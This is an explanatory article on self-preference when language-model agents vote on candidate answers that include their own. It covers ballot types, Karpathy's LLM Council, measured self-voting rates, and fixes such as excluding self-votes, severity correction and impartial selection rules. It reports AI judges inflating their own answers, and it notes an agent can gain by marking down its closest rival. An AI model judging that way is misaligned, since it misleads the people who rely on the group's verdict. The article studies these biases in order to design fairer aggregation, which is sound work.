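# Self-preference when language-model agents vote on candidate answers that include their own

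## How language-model agents vote on their own answers

Large language models often give different answers to the same hard question. A multi-agent system makes use of this by running several models, or several copies of one model, on the same problem and combining their answers. Each running model or copy is called an agent. In some systems, every agent writes an answer, then every agent votes on the answers, and the system returns the winner. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Voting or Consensus?* that voting is appealing because picking the correct solution out of several is often easier than relying on the one solution a single agent produces.

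Each agent votes on a list of candidate answers that includes its own. A vote for its own answer is called a self-vote. Some self-votes are correct because the voter's answer is the best on the list. Others come from self-preference, which means rating one's own answer higher than its quality warrants. Counting self-votes doesn't show how many are of each kind.

### From question to winning answer

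Kaesberg and colleagues ran three agents on each question, all using the same model from Meta's Llama 3 family, and gave each agent a different expert persona suited to the task. The agents discuss the question for three turns and then vote. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source software behind these experiments and includes its prompts. Before the vote, each agent reduces its last message to a bare solution, without explanations or statements of agreement. The program numbers these solutions, sends the full list to every agent and collects the votes. The solution with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the agents discuss for another round and vote again, and the program stops after the fifth turn.

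The voting prompt in *MALLM* (2025) lists the solutions without naming the agents that wrote them, and it does not bar an agent from choosing its own. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) uses the same prompt for simple voting.

Discussion before the vote is optional, and it makes it less clear which answer is an agent's own. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that the first agent to speak tends to set the answer and the others mostly polish it. By the time of the vote, the three candidate answers can be near copies of each other, and a self-vote then means very little. The researchers therefore tried a variant in which every agent drafts alone and then sees only the others' solutions from the previous turn. The average similarity of the final answers (on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning) fell from 0.888 to 0.845. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a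 set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. Independent drafts are also better for studying self-votes, because each answer has a clear author only when agents draft alone.

The ballot itself comes in four main forms:

- On a **plurality** ballot each agent names one answer, and the answer with the most votes wins.
- On an **approval** ballot each agent names as many answers as it finds acceptable, and the answer with the most approvals wins.
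- On a **ranked** ballot each agent puts the answers in order. The standard way to count these is the Borda count, which gives *m* − *i* points to the answer in place *i* out of *m*, so that four answers earn 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- On a **score** ballot (also called range voting) each agent gives every answer a number on a fixed scale, and the highest total wins.

The voting methods in papers do not always match these definitions, despite their labels. Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *RoundTable*, count ranked ballots by giving 1 point to first place, 1/2 to second and 1/3 to third. The gap between first and second is three times the gap between second and third, so this is not a Borda count, which uses equal gaps. Both *RoundTable* and *MALLM* also offer cumulative voting, a relative of the score ballot in which each agent divides a fixed budget of points among the answers. The budget in *MALLM*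 is unclear, because the main text gives 25 points and the printed prompt gives 10.

The form of the ballot also affects what can be inferred from a self-vote. An agent with a plurality ballot has to pass over every other answer to support its own, while an agent with an approval ballot can support them all. When Kaesberg and colleagues tried approval voting, their agents often approved the entire list, and 59% of the approval votes ended without a decision. A high rate of self-approval in that setting would show little more than agreeableness.

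### GEDI and RoundTable

Two designs from 2024 brought this variety of ballots into the field. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 multi-agent systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* and found that most either let one designated agent decide or used plurality voting. Their module, GEDI, collects rankings from the agents and counts them under one of several voting rules. In the main test, ten agents running on the same model ranked the answer options for multiple-choice exam questions. With GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, plurality gave 82.5% correct answers and Borda 81.9%, compared with 75.6% when the program followed one agent's ballot chosen at random. Most of the other models gained less, several of them less than one percentage point.

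The options in GEDI's tests come from the exam, so no agent votes on anything it wrote. The results are therefore a useful baseline for what voting adds when authorship is not a factor, but they don't measure self-preference.

In RoundTable, agents vote on their own work. Each of the ten rounds has a message phase, a proposal phase and a voting phase. The candidates are every agent's latest proposal plus the previous round's decision. The program merges identical proposals, and agents may abstain. If more than one proposal passes, none is adopted and the previous decision stands. Unlike the voters in *MALLM*, a RoundTable agent receives its own name along with the history of the collaboration, which is probably enough for it to identify its own proposal.

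Cho and colleagues ran this procedure on two tasks, but only self-votes in the second bear on self-preference as defined above. In the first, three agents divide three goods among themselves. Each agent values a different good most and is instructed to maximize its own benefit, so an agent that votes for its own proposal may simply be following its instructions. In the second, three agents hold different information about a film and a viewer and try to predict the viewer's rating. They share a goal, so a self-vote is a judgment about whose prediction is most accurate.

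The division of goods shows how much disagreement can reduce a group's total benefit. After three rounds, the group had reached 34% of the greatest possible total benefit under a unanimity rule, compared with 78% to 81% under the other five rules. Agents sticking to their own proposals would produce this result, but so would genuine conflicts of interest.

### Karpathy's LLM Council

The best-known example of the scheme is a weekend project. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, published a small program called LLM Council. Its default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, leading models of the time from four different companies. It works in three stages:

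1. All four models answer the user's question separately.
2. Each model reads the answers under the labels "Response A", "Response B" and so on, comments on the strengths and weaknesses of each, and ranks them from best to worst. The program averages the ranks.
3. One model, the "chairman", reads the answers and the reviews and writes the final reply.

The letters replace the models' names. In *LLM Council*, the blogger akillness reprints the code with notes and says the letters are meant to keep models from favoring their own work.

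In the council's second stage, each model ranks its own answer along with the rest. The code builds one prompt from all the answers and sends it to every member. It doesn't remove a model's rank of its own answer afterwards, so in a council of four, a quarter of the ranks behind each model's average come from the model itself. VentureBeat, however, reported that each model receives the answers "of its counterparts", which would leave out its own. Karpathy's own summary, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), has the models "review and rank each other's work", which could be read either way.

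Several other details of the code matter when LLM Council is used to test impartial voting. The ranking request is a fresh call with no memory of the first stage, so a model can identify its own answer only from the text. The letters follow the fixed order of the member list. If all four models respond, GPT-5.1 is always Response A, and a general preference for the first answer would look like a preference for GPT-5.1. In the last stage, the chairman sees each answer under its model's name, and the default chairman, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote one of them. The chairman receives the written reviews but not the average ranks. The reviews still refer to answers by letter, and the chairman has no key to match letters to names. The vote may influence the final reply but does not determine it.

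Karpathy found the models "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own", according to VentureBeat. When he used the program to read books, they kept praising GPT-5.1 and rated Claude lowest, while he himself found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. These are one user's impressions, without counts. (Later sections report measured self-voting rates.)

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) later applied the same three stages to descriptions of eye patients, using councils of four models. The researchers again hid the models' names, and each model ranked every answer, including its own.

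### Voting, counting and judging

"Voting" also covers procedures in which no agent assesses its own text. The most common is to take the majority of final answers that the agents reach independently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines majority voting as generating a number of solutions and returning the most common answer. *EMS* (2026) uses the term in the same sense for a group of separate agents, and saves computation by stopping before all of them have answered. If five agents solve an equation and three arrive at 12, the system returns 12 without any agent having read another's work. Counting each answer as an agent's vote for itself would make the self-voting rate 100% by construction, so the rate would carry no information.

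Another alternative to voting is to have a single model judge all the candidates. The system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), an entry in a competition on biomedical questions, replaced majority voting with such a judge. A separate model instance scores each candidate for correctness, faithfulness to the source documents and completeness, then either picks the best one or combines several into a better answer. The council in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) doesn't vote either, despite its name. One model analyzes three candidate answers, and a second call to the same model writes the reply from that analysis.

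Voting on written answers is the only procedure in which agents routinely assess their own text. A judge may also assess its own text if it wrote one of the candidates, as LLM Council's chairman did. Results from one procedure do not carry over to another. For example, a finding that majorities of independent answers are accurate gives no reason to think that agents vote fairly on each other's essays.

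### Why a self-vote is not proof of bias

An agent usually writes the answer it takes to be correct. If it then has to choose the best of three answers, including its own, consistency alone would lead it to choose its own. It would be strange for an agent never to do so, and if that agent were the strongest in the group, it would vote badly.

Suppose three agents answer 100 questions, and one of them votes for its own answer on 60 of them. It may have voted perfectly if its answer was the best of the three on 60 questions, but if its answer was the best on only 20, at least 40 of its votes went to an inferior answer. The self-voting rate is 60% in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a gold label, an independent verdict on which answer is correct or better. Agreement among the models is not a substitute, because models can agree with each other, or with themselves, due to a shared bias,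 as Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

A model can also show self-preference without voting for itself, for example by ranking its own answer second of four when it is the worst. Karpathy's observation could hold even if this happens often.

Even when an agent votes for its own wrong answer, the cause is unclear. The agent may have misread the question both when it answered and when it voted, in which case another agent's answer with the same mistake would have looked just as good to it. The most informative experiments therefore hold the content fixed and vary the authorship. They compare how an agent judges its own wrong answer with how it judges an equally wrong answer from someone else, or they show it the same text under different names.

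The cause of a self-vote matters because the three remedies in the following sections work on different causes. Anonymization, as in LLM Council, removes names but leaves style and wording in place, and it cannot correct a misreading that the agent brings to both answering and voting. Self-vote exclusion bars agents from voting for their own answers or drops such votes from the count, as the software package *Multi-LLM council system with peer review and synthesis* does by default. Exclusion works whatever the reason for the self-vote, but it also discards correct self-votes. An outside panel gives the decision to models that wrote none of the candidates. How much this helps depends on whether the panel's models make the same mistakes as the models that wrote the answers, which is a real possibility when they come from the same family.

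## How self-votes change the count

Whether self-preference changes the winner depends partly on how the program counts the votes. The counting rules are simple enough to work out the effect by hand. Examples below that name no source are hypothetical and assume that agents judge every answer except their own on merit.

### Plurality

Suppose five agents, A to E, each write an answer, labeled with the agent's letter, and then vote for one. If authorship played no part, agents A, C and D would vote for answer A, and B and E would vote for answer B, so answer A would win 3–2. Agents A and B would be voting for their own answers, but they would have voted the same way if someone else had written them.

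Suppose C and D vote for themselves instead. A keeps only its own vote, and B wins with two. The self-votes take support from A without helping C or D, and the benefit goes to B, whose author voted on merit. Checking whether winning answers tend to receive self-votes would therefore miss the problem.

No agent in this example changed its view of A and B, and three of the five still prefer A. Independence from irrelevant alternatives is the principle that the choice between A and B should depend only on how the voters compare those two. Plurality voting violates this principle, which is one of Zhao and colleagues' objections to the rule. Each agent that switches its vote from A to its own answer cuts A's lead over B by one vote, or by two if its own answer is B.

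The two forms of self-vote exclusion, barring self-votes beforehand and discarding them afterwards, give different winners here.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Votes for D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents vote on merit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| C and D vote for themselves | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Program bars self-votes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Program discards self-votes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |

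Barring self-votes returns C's and D's votes to A. It also forces A and B to vote for someone else, and if each ranks the other second, their votes swap and the result is again 3–2. Discarding self-votes removes the votes of A, B, C and D, leaving only E's vote for B. No later correction can recover C's and D's preference for A over B, because they never recorded it.

Barring self-votes isn't always better than discarding them, however. Suppose three agents vote on merit, and A's answer is the best. A and C vote for A's answer, and B votes for C's, so A wins 2–1. If the program bars self-votes and A considers C's answer second best, A has to vote for it, and C wins 2–1. Discarding A's self-vote would instead leave a 1–1 tie.

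### Ties

If every agent votes for itself, every answer gets one vote and the ballots contain no information about quality. If all agents but one vote for themselves, the remaining agent's choice wins with two votes, so that agent decides alone. Both outcomes can be common at self-voting rates well below 100%. If each of four agents votes for itself 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so on 41% of questions, producing a four-way tie. Exactly three do so on another 41%, leaving the decision to the fourth.

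Four agents can also tie 2–2, for example when two vote for themselves and the other two split between them. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) reports 46 tied votes among agents that included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok-4 when voters could see who wrote each answer. All 46 involved at least one self-voter. This is weak evidence that self-votes caused the ties, because GPT-5 voted for itself 88.4% of the time in this condition, so most untied votes probably had a self-voter too. The difference between conditions is more informative, with 43 ties involving two or more self-voters when names were visible and 22 when they were hidden.

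When every agent votes for itself, the harm depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the system sends the agents back to discuss, as Kaesberg and colleagues' did, the vote mostly just takes more time. If it picks the first answer on the list, the agent that wrote that answer wins. Discarding the self-votes doesn't help, because no votes remain. Barring self-votes forces agents to compare the other answers, but three agents can still tie if they vote for each other in a circle.

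### Rankings

Suppose four agents each wrote one of the answers A, B, C and D, and all agree that this is the right order. On honest ballots, the Borda count gives the answers 12, 8, 4 and 0 points. If each agent moves its own answer to first place and leaves the rest in order, the totals become 9, 7, 5 and 3. The order stays the same, but A's lead over B shrinks from four points to two.

The same holds for any group of *N* agents who agree on the order. The answer in place *i* gets *N* − 1 points from its own author. The *i* − 1 authors ranked above it each still give it *N* − *i* points, and the *N* − *i* authors ranked below it each give it one point less because they move their own answers ahead of it. The total is (*N* − 1) + (*N* − *i*)(*N* − 2). Neighboring answers are *N* − 2 points apart instead of *N*, which shrinks each gap by a fifth with ten agents and by two thirds with three.

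Ranked ballots are less vulnerable to the vote-splitting in the plurality example. Suppose that, among the same five agents, A, C and D honestly rank the answers A, B, C, D, E, while B and E rank them B, A, C, D, E. With four points for first place down to zero for last, A beats B by 18 points to 17. If C and D move their own answers to first place, A still beats B, by 16 to 15, because their ballots still rank A above B. A plurality ballot would not record that preference.

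Self-preference can still change the winner under a Borda count. An agent that moves its own answer from second place to first gives it a point and takes one from the answer it displaces, so its vote alone can overturn a one-point lead held by that answer. As a side effect, the move can also hurt one rival relative to another. If agent C's honest ranking is A, C, B and it moves its own answer to the top, A loses a point and B's score stays the same.

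Excluding self-ranks doesn't change the order of the answers if every agent puts itself first, because each answer gets the same *N* − 1 points from its own author. In the four-agent example, removing those points leaves 6, 4, 2 and 0, which is three less for every answer. On ranked ballots, exclusion matters when agents differ in how much they favor themselves. It matters less whether the program bars self-ranks or discards them, because the agent's ranking of the other answers is on the ballot either way. The choice matters more in cumulative voting, where an agent that gives itself most of its points has few left for the other answers.

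Models show moderate self-preference in real rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank all eight of their answers to 620 clinical questions, with names hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions closer to first than the other seven models did. Each position is worth one Borda point and each model casts one of the eight ballots, so this bias improves an answer's average rank by about 0.15 positions, before subtracting what the answer loses when other models promote their own. A shift this small can change the winner only in a close contest. The bias varied substantially between models.

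*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which self-votes changed the winner. Six models, three versions of GPT-4o and three of Claude, ranked anonymized answers that included their own. The researchers combined the ballots with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the ranking that contradicts the ballots on the fewest pairs, then repeated the count treating each model's rank of itself as missing. They fairly describe the differences as consistently small, but on GenMath, a set of mathematics questions written by GPT-4, the winner changed. With self-ranks included, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o came first, with an average rank of 2.25 against 2.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without them, Sonnet came first, with an average rank of 2.33 against 2.51 for GPT-4o.

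Their self-ranks may explain the change in order. GPT-4o gave itself an average rank of 2.08, better than the 2.74 it received from the other models, while Sonnet gave itself 3.22, worse than the 2.55 it received from others. The gap at the top is narrow enough that chance may have played a role, and the change doesn't establish which model was better. The order of all six models stayed the same on the other two datasets in the comparison, GenOverall and GenChinese.

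### Scores

With score ballots, we can state exactly when self-preference matters. Let $q_j$ be the quality of answer $j$, $g_i$ the generosity of judge $i$ (negative for a harsh judge), and $b_j$ the extra points that agent $j$ gives its own answer. Judge $i$ then gives answer $j$ a score of $q_j + g_i$, plus $b_j$ if judge $i$ wrote that answer. This simplified model leaves out random error and assumes that a judge is equally generous to every answer.

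If all $N$ agents score all answers, the total for answer $j$ is

$$N q_j + (g_1 + \dots + g_N) + b_j.$$

The sum in the middle is the same for every answer, because every judge scores every answer. It cancels when one compares two answers, $j$ and $k$, whose totals differ by

$$N(q_j - q_k) + (b_j - b_k).$$

If all agents favor their own answers equally, $b_j - b_k$ is zero and self-preference doesn't change the ranking. Otherwise, a worse answer $k$ overtakes a better answer $j$ when $b_k - b_j$ is larger than $N(q_j - q_k)$. Suppose $j$ is worth 7.0 points and $k$ is worth 6.8. In a group of three, $k$ wins if its author's bias is more than 0.6 points larger than that of $j$'s author. In a group of ten, the difference must exceed 2 points, because each agent contributes a smaller share of the total.

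Agents with the same inclination to favor themselves may still show unequal bias, because weaker answers have more room to rise. On a ten-point scale, an agent whose answer deserves a 9 can add only one point, while an agent whose answer deserves a 4 can add six. Similarly, in the Borda example, moving to first place gained A nothing and D three places. Self-preference of this kind narrows the gap between weaker and stronger answers.

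In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven open-weight models graded their own and one another's answers to questions about images. After the researchers subtracted each model's average result as an answerer and its average leniency as a judge, every model still favored itself, by 2.6 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, gained the most, at 12.9 points, while Ministral-3-8B gained 0.5. Averaging the eleven judges' verdicts would shrink the 12.9 points to about 1.2. The study instead uses the majority verdict, so a model's own verdict decides whether its answer counts as correct only if the other ten split evenly.

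*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found large differences between judges. Two of its ten judges had almost no gap between the scores they gave themselves and others. It is therefore a poor assumption that everyone's bias cancels out in real groups, although a large group dilutes the bias that remains.

### Excluding self-scores rewards harsh judges

The obvious response is to leave self-scores out. That removes $b_j$ entirely, but it creates a different problem. Each answer now has a slightly different set of judges, because its own author is missing, and the generosity terms no longer cancel. The average score of answer $j$ becomes $q_j$ plus the average generosity of everyone except $j$. The gap between two answers is

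$$(q_j - q_k) + \frac{g_k - g_j}{N - 1}.$$

If $j$ is harsher than $k$, the second term is positive and $j$ gains, because $j$ judges $k$'s answer but not its own.

Suppose three agents write equally good answers, worth 7 points each. X marks everyone 2 points low, and Y and Z mark accurately.

| Judge | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (5) | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | (7) | 7 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | (7) |
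| Average with self-scores | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Average without self-scores | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The three answers tie, as they should, when self-scores are included, but excluding those scores makes X win by a full point. No agent in the table has any self-preference, so the exclusion causes the error.

Whether keeping or dropping self-scores causes the larger error depends on the group. Keeping them leaves an error of $(b_j - b_k)/N$ in the average gap, and dropping them leaves one of $(g_k - g_j)/(N-1)$. The models in *Composition, Not Conversation* differed far more in leniency than in self-preference, with average grades ranging from 40.4% to 72.0%. The formulas imply that, if their grades were averaged, keeping self-grades would distort the gap between two models by at most a little over 1 percentage point, while dropping them could distort it by about 3.

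A judge can also exploit this effect, and teachers who let students grade each other's contributions to group work have faced this problem. *Using the method of Normalisation for mapping group marks to individual marks* (Chowdhury, 2019) gives an example of four students who share a group mark of 70 and rate each other but not themselves. Each student's individual mark is the group mark multiplied by the student's total rating and divided by the group's average total. Peter gets 71.83. If he lowers his rating of John from 14 to 4, the group average falls and Peter's own mark rises to 75.80.

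The usual remedy is to divide each rating by the total the rater gave out, so that harsh and generous raters distribute the same amount. Peter's mark is then 71.57 whether or not he marks John down. John's mark still falls if he does, and Chowdhury points out that a student with a grudge can use this to sabotage a classmate.

### Separating harsh judges from weak answers

For scores, the equivalent of dividing by a rater's total is subtracting each judge's average from its scores. This works in the table above, where every score becomes zero and the three answers tie. But a judge's average depends on which answers it scored as well as how harsh it is. The agent with the best answer doesn't score that answer, so its average is low even if it isn't harsh.

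Suppose three accurate judges wrote answers worth 8, 7 and 6. The author of the 8 scores only the 7 and the 6, for an average of 6.5, while the author of the 6 has an average of 7.5. After subtracting each judge's average from its scores, the answers average 0.75, 0 and −0.75. The order is still right, but the gaps are a quarter smaller. Under the scoring model above, the subtraction multiplies the gaps by $1 - 1/(N-1)^2$, so they shrink very little in a large group.

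Subtracting each judge's average from its scores can put the answers in the wrong order when judges score different sets of answers. The sets may differ because a judge returns unusable scores, or because the designers save money by giving each judge only part of the list. Gao and colleagues tested a version in which each model ranked three answers instead of six. Suppose answers P, Q and R are worth 9, 8 and 4. One accurate judge scores P and Q, with an average of 8.5, and another scores Q and R, with an average of 6. After the subtraction, P has 0.5, while Q has −0.5 from the first judge and 2 from the second, an average of 0.75. Q overtakes P because the second judge also scored R, a much worse answer.

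The better fix is to estimate the answers' quality and the judges' severity together. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, describe how to do this for human panels, building on a method the statistician Ronald Fisher developed for crop trials. One assumes that each score is the sum of an answer's value, a judge's bias and random error, then chooses the values and biases that minimize the squared errors. In the example with P, Q and R, both judges gave Q an 8, so their estimated biases are equal and P comes first. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* uses the same kind of model to estimate how much human evaluators differ in leniency.

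The method requires that shared answers connect all the judges, directly or through other judges. If two groups of judges have no answers in common, one cannot tell from the scores whether a group is harsh or received weak answers. Adding a constant to every answer's value and subtracting it from every judge's bias leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so one also has to fix the scale, for example by making the biases sum to zero.

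MacKay and colleagues simulated a panel of 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items on a 100-point scale. With two assessors per item, plain averages were off by about 10 points. Plain averages needed more than six assessors per item to reduce the error to 6 points, while Fisher's method needed only two or three. The simulation favored Fisher's method because the scores followed the same additive model that the method fits, and the assessors' biases varied as much as the quality of the items. Real language-model judges may be harsh on some kinds of answers and lenient on others, which a single number per judge cannot capture.

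When every agent scores every answer except its own, there is a formula for the fit. Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018), in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, give it for families whose members rate one another. Let $R_j$ be the average score that agent $j$ receives, $S_j$ the average score it gives, and $M$ the average of all scores. The quality of answer $j$, relative to the group average, is

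$$\frac{(N-1)^2}{N(N-2)} R_j + \frac{N-1}{N(N-2)} S_j - \frac{N-1}{N-2} M.$$

The middle term corrects for severity. An agent that gives low scores has an advantage because it doesn't receive them itself, and its low $S_j$ offsets that advantage. In the table above, X receives 7 on average and gives 5, while Y and Z receive 6 and give 7. The formula gives all three a relative quality of zero. With two agents, the denominators are zero and the formula fails, since a low score could equally mean a harsh judge or a weak answer. Loncke and colleagues note that plain averages would be enough if self-scores were available and trustworthy.

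With three agents and one question, the fit estimates five independent quantities from six scores, so random error has a large influence. Estimating severity over many questions is safer if each judge's severity stays roughly constant. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models score one another on 420 questions and left self-scores out of the ranking. Fitting answer quality and judge severity together moved no model by more than one place. This is reassuring for large groups but weaker evidence for small ones, because a one-point difference in severity changes the average gap between two answers by 0.09 points with twelve agents and by 0.5 points with three.

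Even with this repair, Margalit and colleagues point out, an agent can still affect its own rank through the scores it gives competitors. Subtracting the agent's general severity won't help if it marks down only its closest rival. Preventing that requires an impartial rule, under which no agent's ballot can affect that agent's chances.

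## Voting rules that stop a ballot from affecting its author's chances

Even when agents can't vote for their own answers, their ballots can still affect their chances of winning. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each vote for one answer other than their own. B votes for A's answer and C votes for B's. If A votes for B's answer, B wins 2–1. If A votes for C's, every answer has one vote, and a random tie-break gives A a one-in-three chance. A therefore gains by voting for C's answer instead of that of B, its closest rival, even if it thinks B's is the best.

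An agent can downgrade a rival in this way instead of voting for itself, and this also works on ranked and score ballots. In *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights*, Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg (2023) point out that human reviewers have the same incentive when their own papers are close to being selected.

*Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) shows that when the agent with the most votes wins, no tie-breaking method can stop a ballot from affecting its author's chances. Suppose each agent receives exactly one vote and the tie-break picks B. If B had voted for someone else, that agent would have had two votes and won outright, so B's victory depended on B's own ballot.

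To define an impartial rule exactly, let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s ballot, $x_{-i}$ the ballots of all the others, and $p_i$ the chance that agent $i$'s answer wins. A rule is impartial if

$$p_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = p_i(x_i', x_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, any two ballots $x_i$ and $x_i'$ it could cast, and any ballots from the others. An agent's ballot may still affect which of the other agents wins.

### Rules without chance

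Some impartial rules are trivial, such as always returning the same agent's answer or choosing one at random. Designing an impartial rule whose result also reflects the votes is harder.

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied agents that may approve any number of others or abstain. They showed that a deterministic (non-random) impartial rule can pick an agent with no votes over one with a vote, even when there are only two agents. Suppose A and B vote for each other and the rule picks A. If B abstains instead, A has no votes and B has one. But B's ballot can't affect B's chances, so the rule must still pick A. The same can happen in a larger group if everyone else abstains.

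Selecting several winners doesn't help if the number is fixed. Even a rule that selects all agents but one will sometimes leave out the only agent with any votes. Suppose a rule selects *k* of *n* agents and leaves out agent Z when nobody votes. If each of the other *n* − 1 agents either votes for Z or abstains, there are $2^{n-1}$ possible sets of ballots. A rule that never leaves out the only agent with votes must select Z in all of these except the one without votes, which is an odd number of times. It selects every other agent an even number of times, because the sets come in pairs that differ only in that agent's ballot, which can't affect whether the agent is selected. The total number of selections is therefore odd. This is a contradiction, because the total must equal *k* times $2^{n-1}$, which is even.

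These arguments depend on abstention, which a council program can simply forbid. Holzman and Moulin therefore required every agent to name exactly one other agent. Deterministic impartial rules can do better in this setting, but none can guarantee both of the following:

- An agent that all the others name always wins.
- An agent that nobody names never wins.

Their rule "majority with default" does not provide the second guarantee. The designer picks a default agent in advance and ignores its ballot. Another agent wins if it has a strict majority of the remaining votes, and otherwise the default agent wins. In the earlier plurality example with self-votes barred, B, C and D vote for A, and A and E vote for B. If E is the default, A has three of the four remaining votes and wins. If C is the default, A has only two of the four, so C wins with no votes.

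A variant drops the first guarantee instead. One agent names the default but can never win. This resembles a council with a chairman whose own answer isn't a candidate.

Holzman and Moulin also proved that an impartial rule in this setting must always return the same winner if it uses only vote totals. Under such a rule, whether an agent wins can depend only on its own total. Suppose A wins when everyone has one vote, and B wins in another case with, say, three votes. Some set of ballots gives A one vote and B three, and both would then have to win. The program must therefore track who cast each ballot, but it can still withhold the answers' authorship from the voters.

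They did find rules that spread influence more evenly. These rules divide agents into districts, find a majority winner in each, and let everyone else choose among the local winners. Such a rule needs at least seven agents, which is more than most councils of language models have.

### Rules that use chance

Randomized rules can give better guarantees than deterministic ones. The standard measure is the ratio of the winner's expected number of votes to the highest number any agent received. A guarantee of one half means that this ratio is at least one half for every possible set of ballots.

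Alon and colleagues proposed a simple rule of this kind. The program flips a coin for each agent to make it either a voter or a candidate. It counts only the voters' ballots and returns the candidate with the most votes. If there are no candidates, it picks an agent at random. Voters can't win and candidates' ballots don't count, so the rule is impartial.

The rule guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the agent with the most votes. That agent is a candidate half the time, and when it is, half of its supporters are voters on average. The rule can't guarantee more because, if the whole group casts only one vote, that vote counts only when its author is a voter and its recipient is a candidate, which happens a quarter of the time.

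If agents may abstain, no impartial rule can guarantee that the winner's expected number of votes is more than half the highest number any agent receives. When two agents vote for each other, at least one of them has no more than a one-half chance of winning. If that agent abstains instead, its chance stays the same because the rule is impartial, but it is now the only agent that has received a vote.

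Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, found a rule that reaches this limit, the permutation mechanism:

1. The program puts the agents in random order and makes the first one the provisional winner, with a count of zero.
2. It takes the next agent and counts its votes from agents earlier in the order, leaving out the provisional winner's vote.
3. If this count is at least as high as the provisional winner's, the new agent takes over. The program then adds the displaced agent's vote to the new agent's count if it voted for that agent.
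4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 to the end of the order and returns the last provisional winner.

The rule is impartial because it counts a vote only once the agent that cast it can no longer win.

Better guarantees are possible if every agent must vote for exactly one other, because this rules out the hardest case, a single vote in the whole group. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm proved in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) that the permutation mechanism guarantees two thirds in this setting, up from the earlier 67/108 (about 0.62). They also proved that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 76/105 (about 0.72) across all group sizes.

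The smallest councils can use an even simpler rule, in which the program draws one ballot at random and returns the answer it names. An agent's chance of winning is the number of votes it received divided by the number of agents, and its own ballot can't change that because it always names someone else. The worst case with three agents is a 2–1–0 vote, where the winner has 5/3 votes on average, or 5/6 of the maximum. With four agents it is 2–1–1–0, which gives 3/4. These match Fischer and Klimm's upper limits for three and four agents, so no impartial rule has a better guarantee at those sizes. The rule works badly in large groups. If one of 100 agents has ten votes and 90 others have one each, the agent with ten votes wins only 10% of the time.

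### What impartiality costs a panel of five

With the five agents above, ignoring about half the ballots can change the result. A has three votes, from B, C and D, and B has two, from A and E. Suppose the coins make C and E voters and the other three candidates. Only C's vote for A and E's vote for B count, so A's 3–2 lead becomes a 1–1 tie. The program ignores the votes for A from B and D because B and D are candidates. If the coins instead make A a voter and B a candidate, A can't win, and B wins with the help of A's vote.

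Working through all 32 possible splits, and all 120 possible orders for the permutation mechanism, gives these chances of winning:

| Rule | A (3 votes) | B (2 votes) | C, D or E (no votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality with self-votes barred | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random split into voters and candidates | 41.9% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
| Permutation mechanism | 61.7% | 38.3% | 0% |
| One ballot drawn at random | 60% | 40% | 0% |

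The random split returns an answer that nobody voted for in about a quarter of cases, mostly when A and B both become voters. The other two impartial rules avoid this, but they still fail to select the favorite about 40% of the time.

The runner-up may also be correct, so the loss in votes can differ from the loss in accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of GEDI, following one random ballot instead of the plurality lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about seven points and that of several other models by less than one. However, those agents could always vote for the exam option they thought best, while an agent that can't vote for its own answer may have to vote for a wrong one.

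A forecast of the winner can help the permutation mechanism select an agent with more votes. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025), the agent forecast to win goes at the end of the mechanism's order, so that nearly all of its votes count. When each agent casts one vote, a correct forecast guarantees a winner with the highest number of votes, and a wrong one still guarantees at least half that number on average. The paper suggests that the forecast could come from a language model that doesn't vote. In the panel of five, a forecast of A would make A win every time. This is a theoretical result, and its value in practice depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

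### Selecting several answers

Tamura and Ohseto (2014) showed in *Impartial nomination correspondences* that an impartial rule can meet both of Holzman and Moulin's guarantees if it may sometimes return more than one winner. In one version of their approach, described in *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023), the program selects every agent that would have come first if it had not voted, and breaks ties by a fixed order. If each agent has one vote, this selects at most two agents, each within one vote of the highest total.

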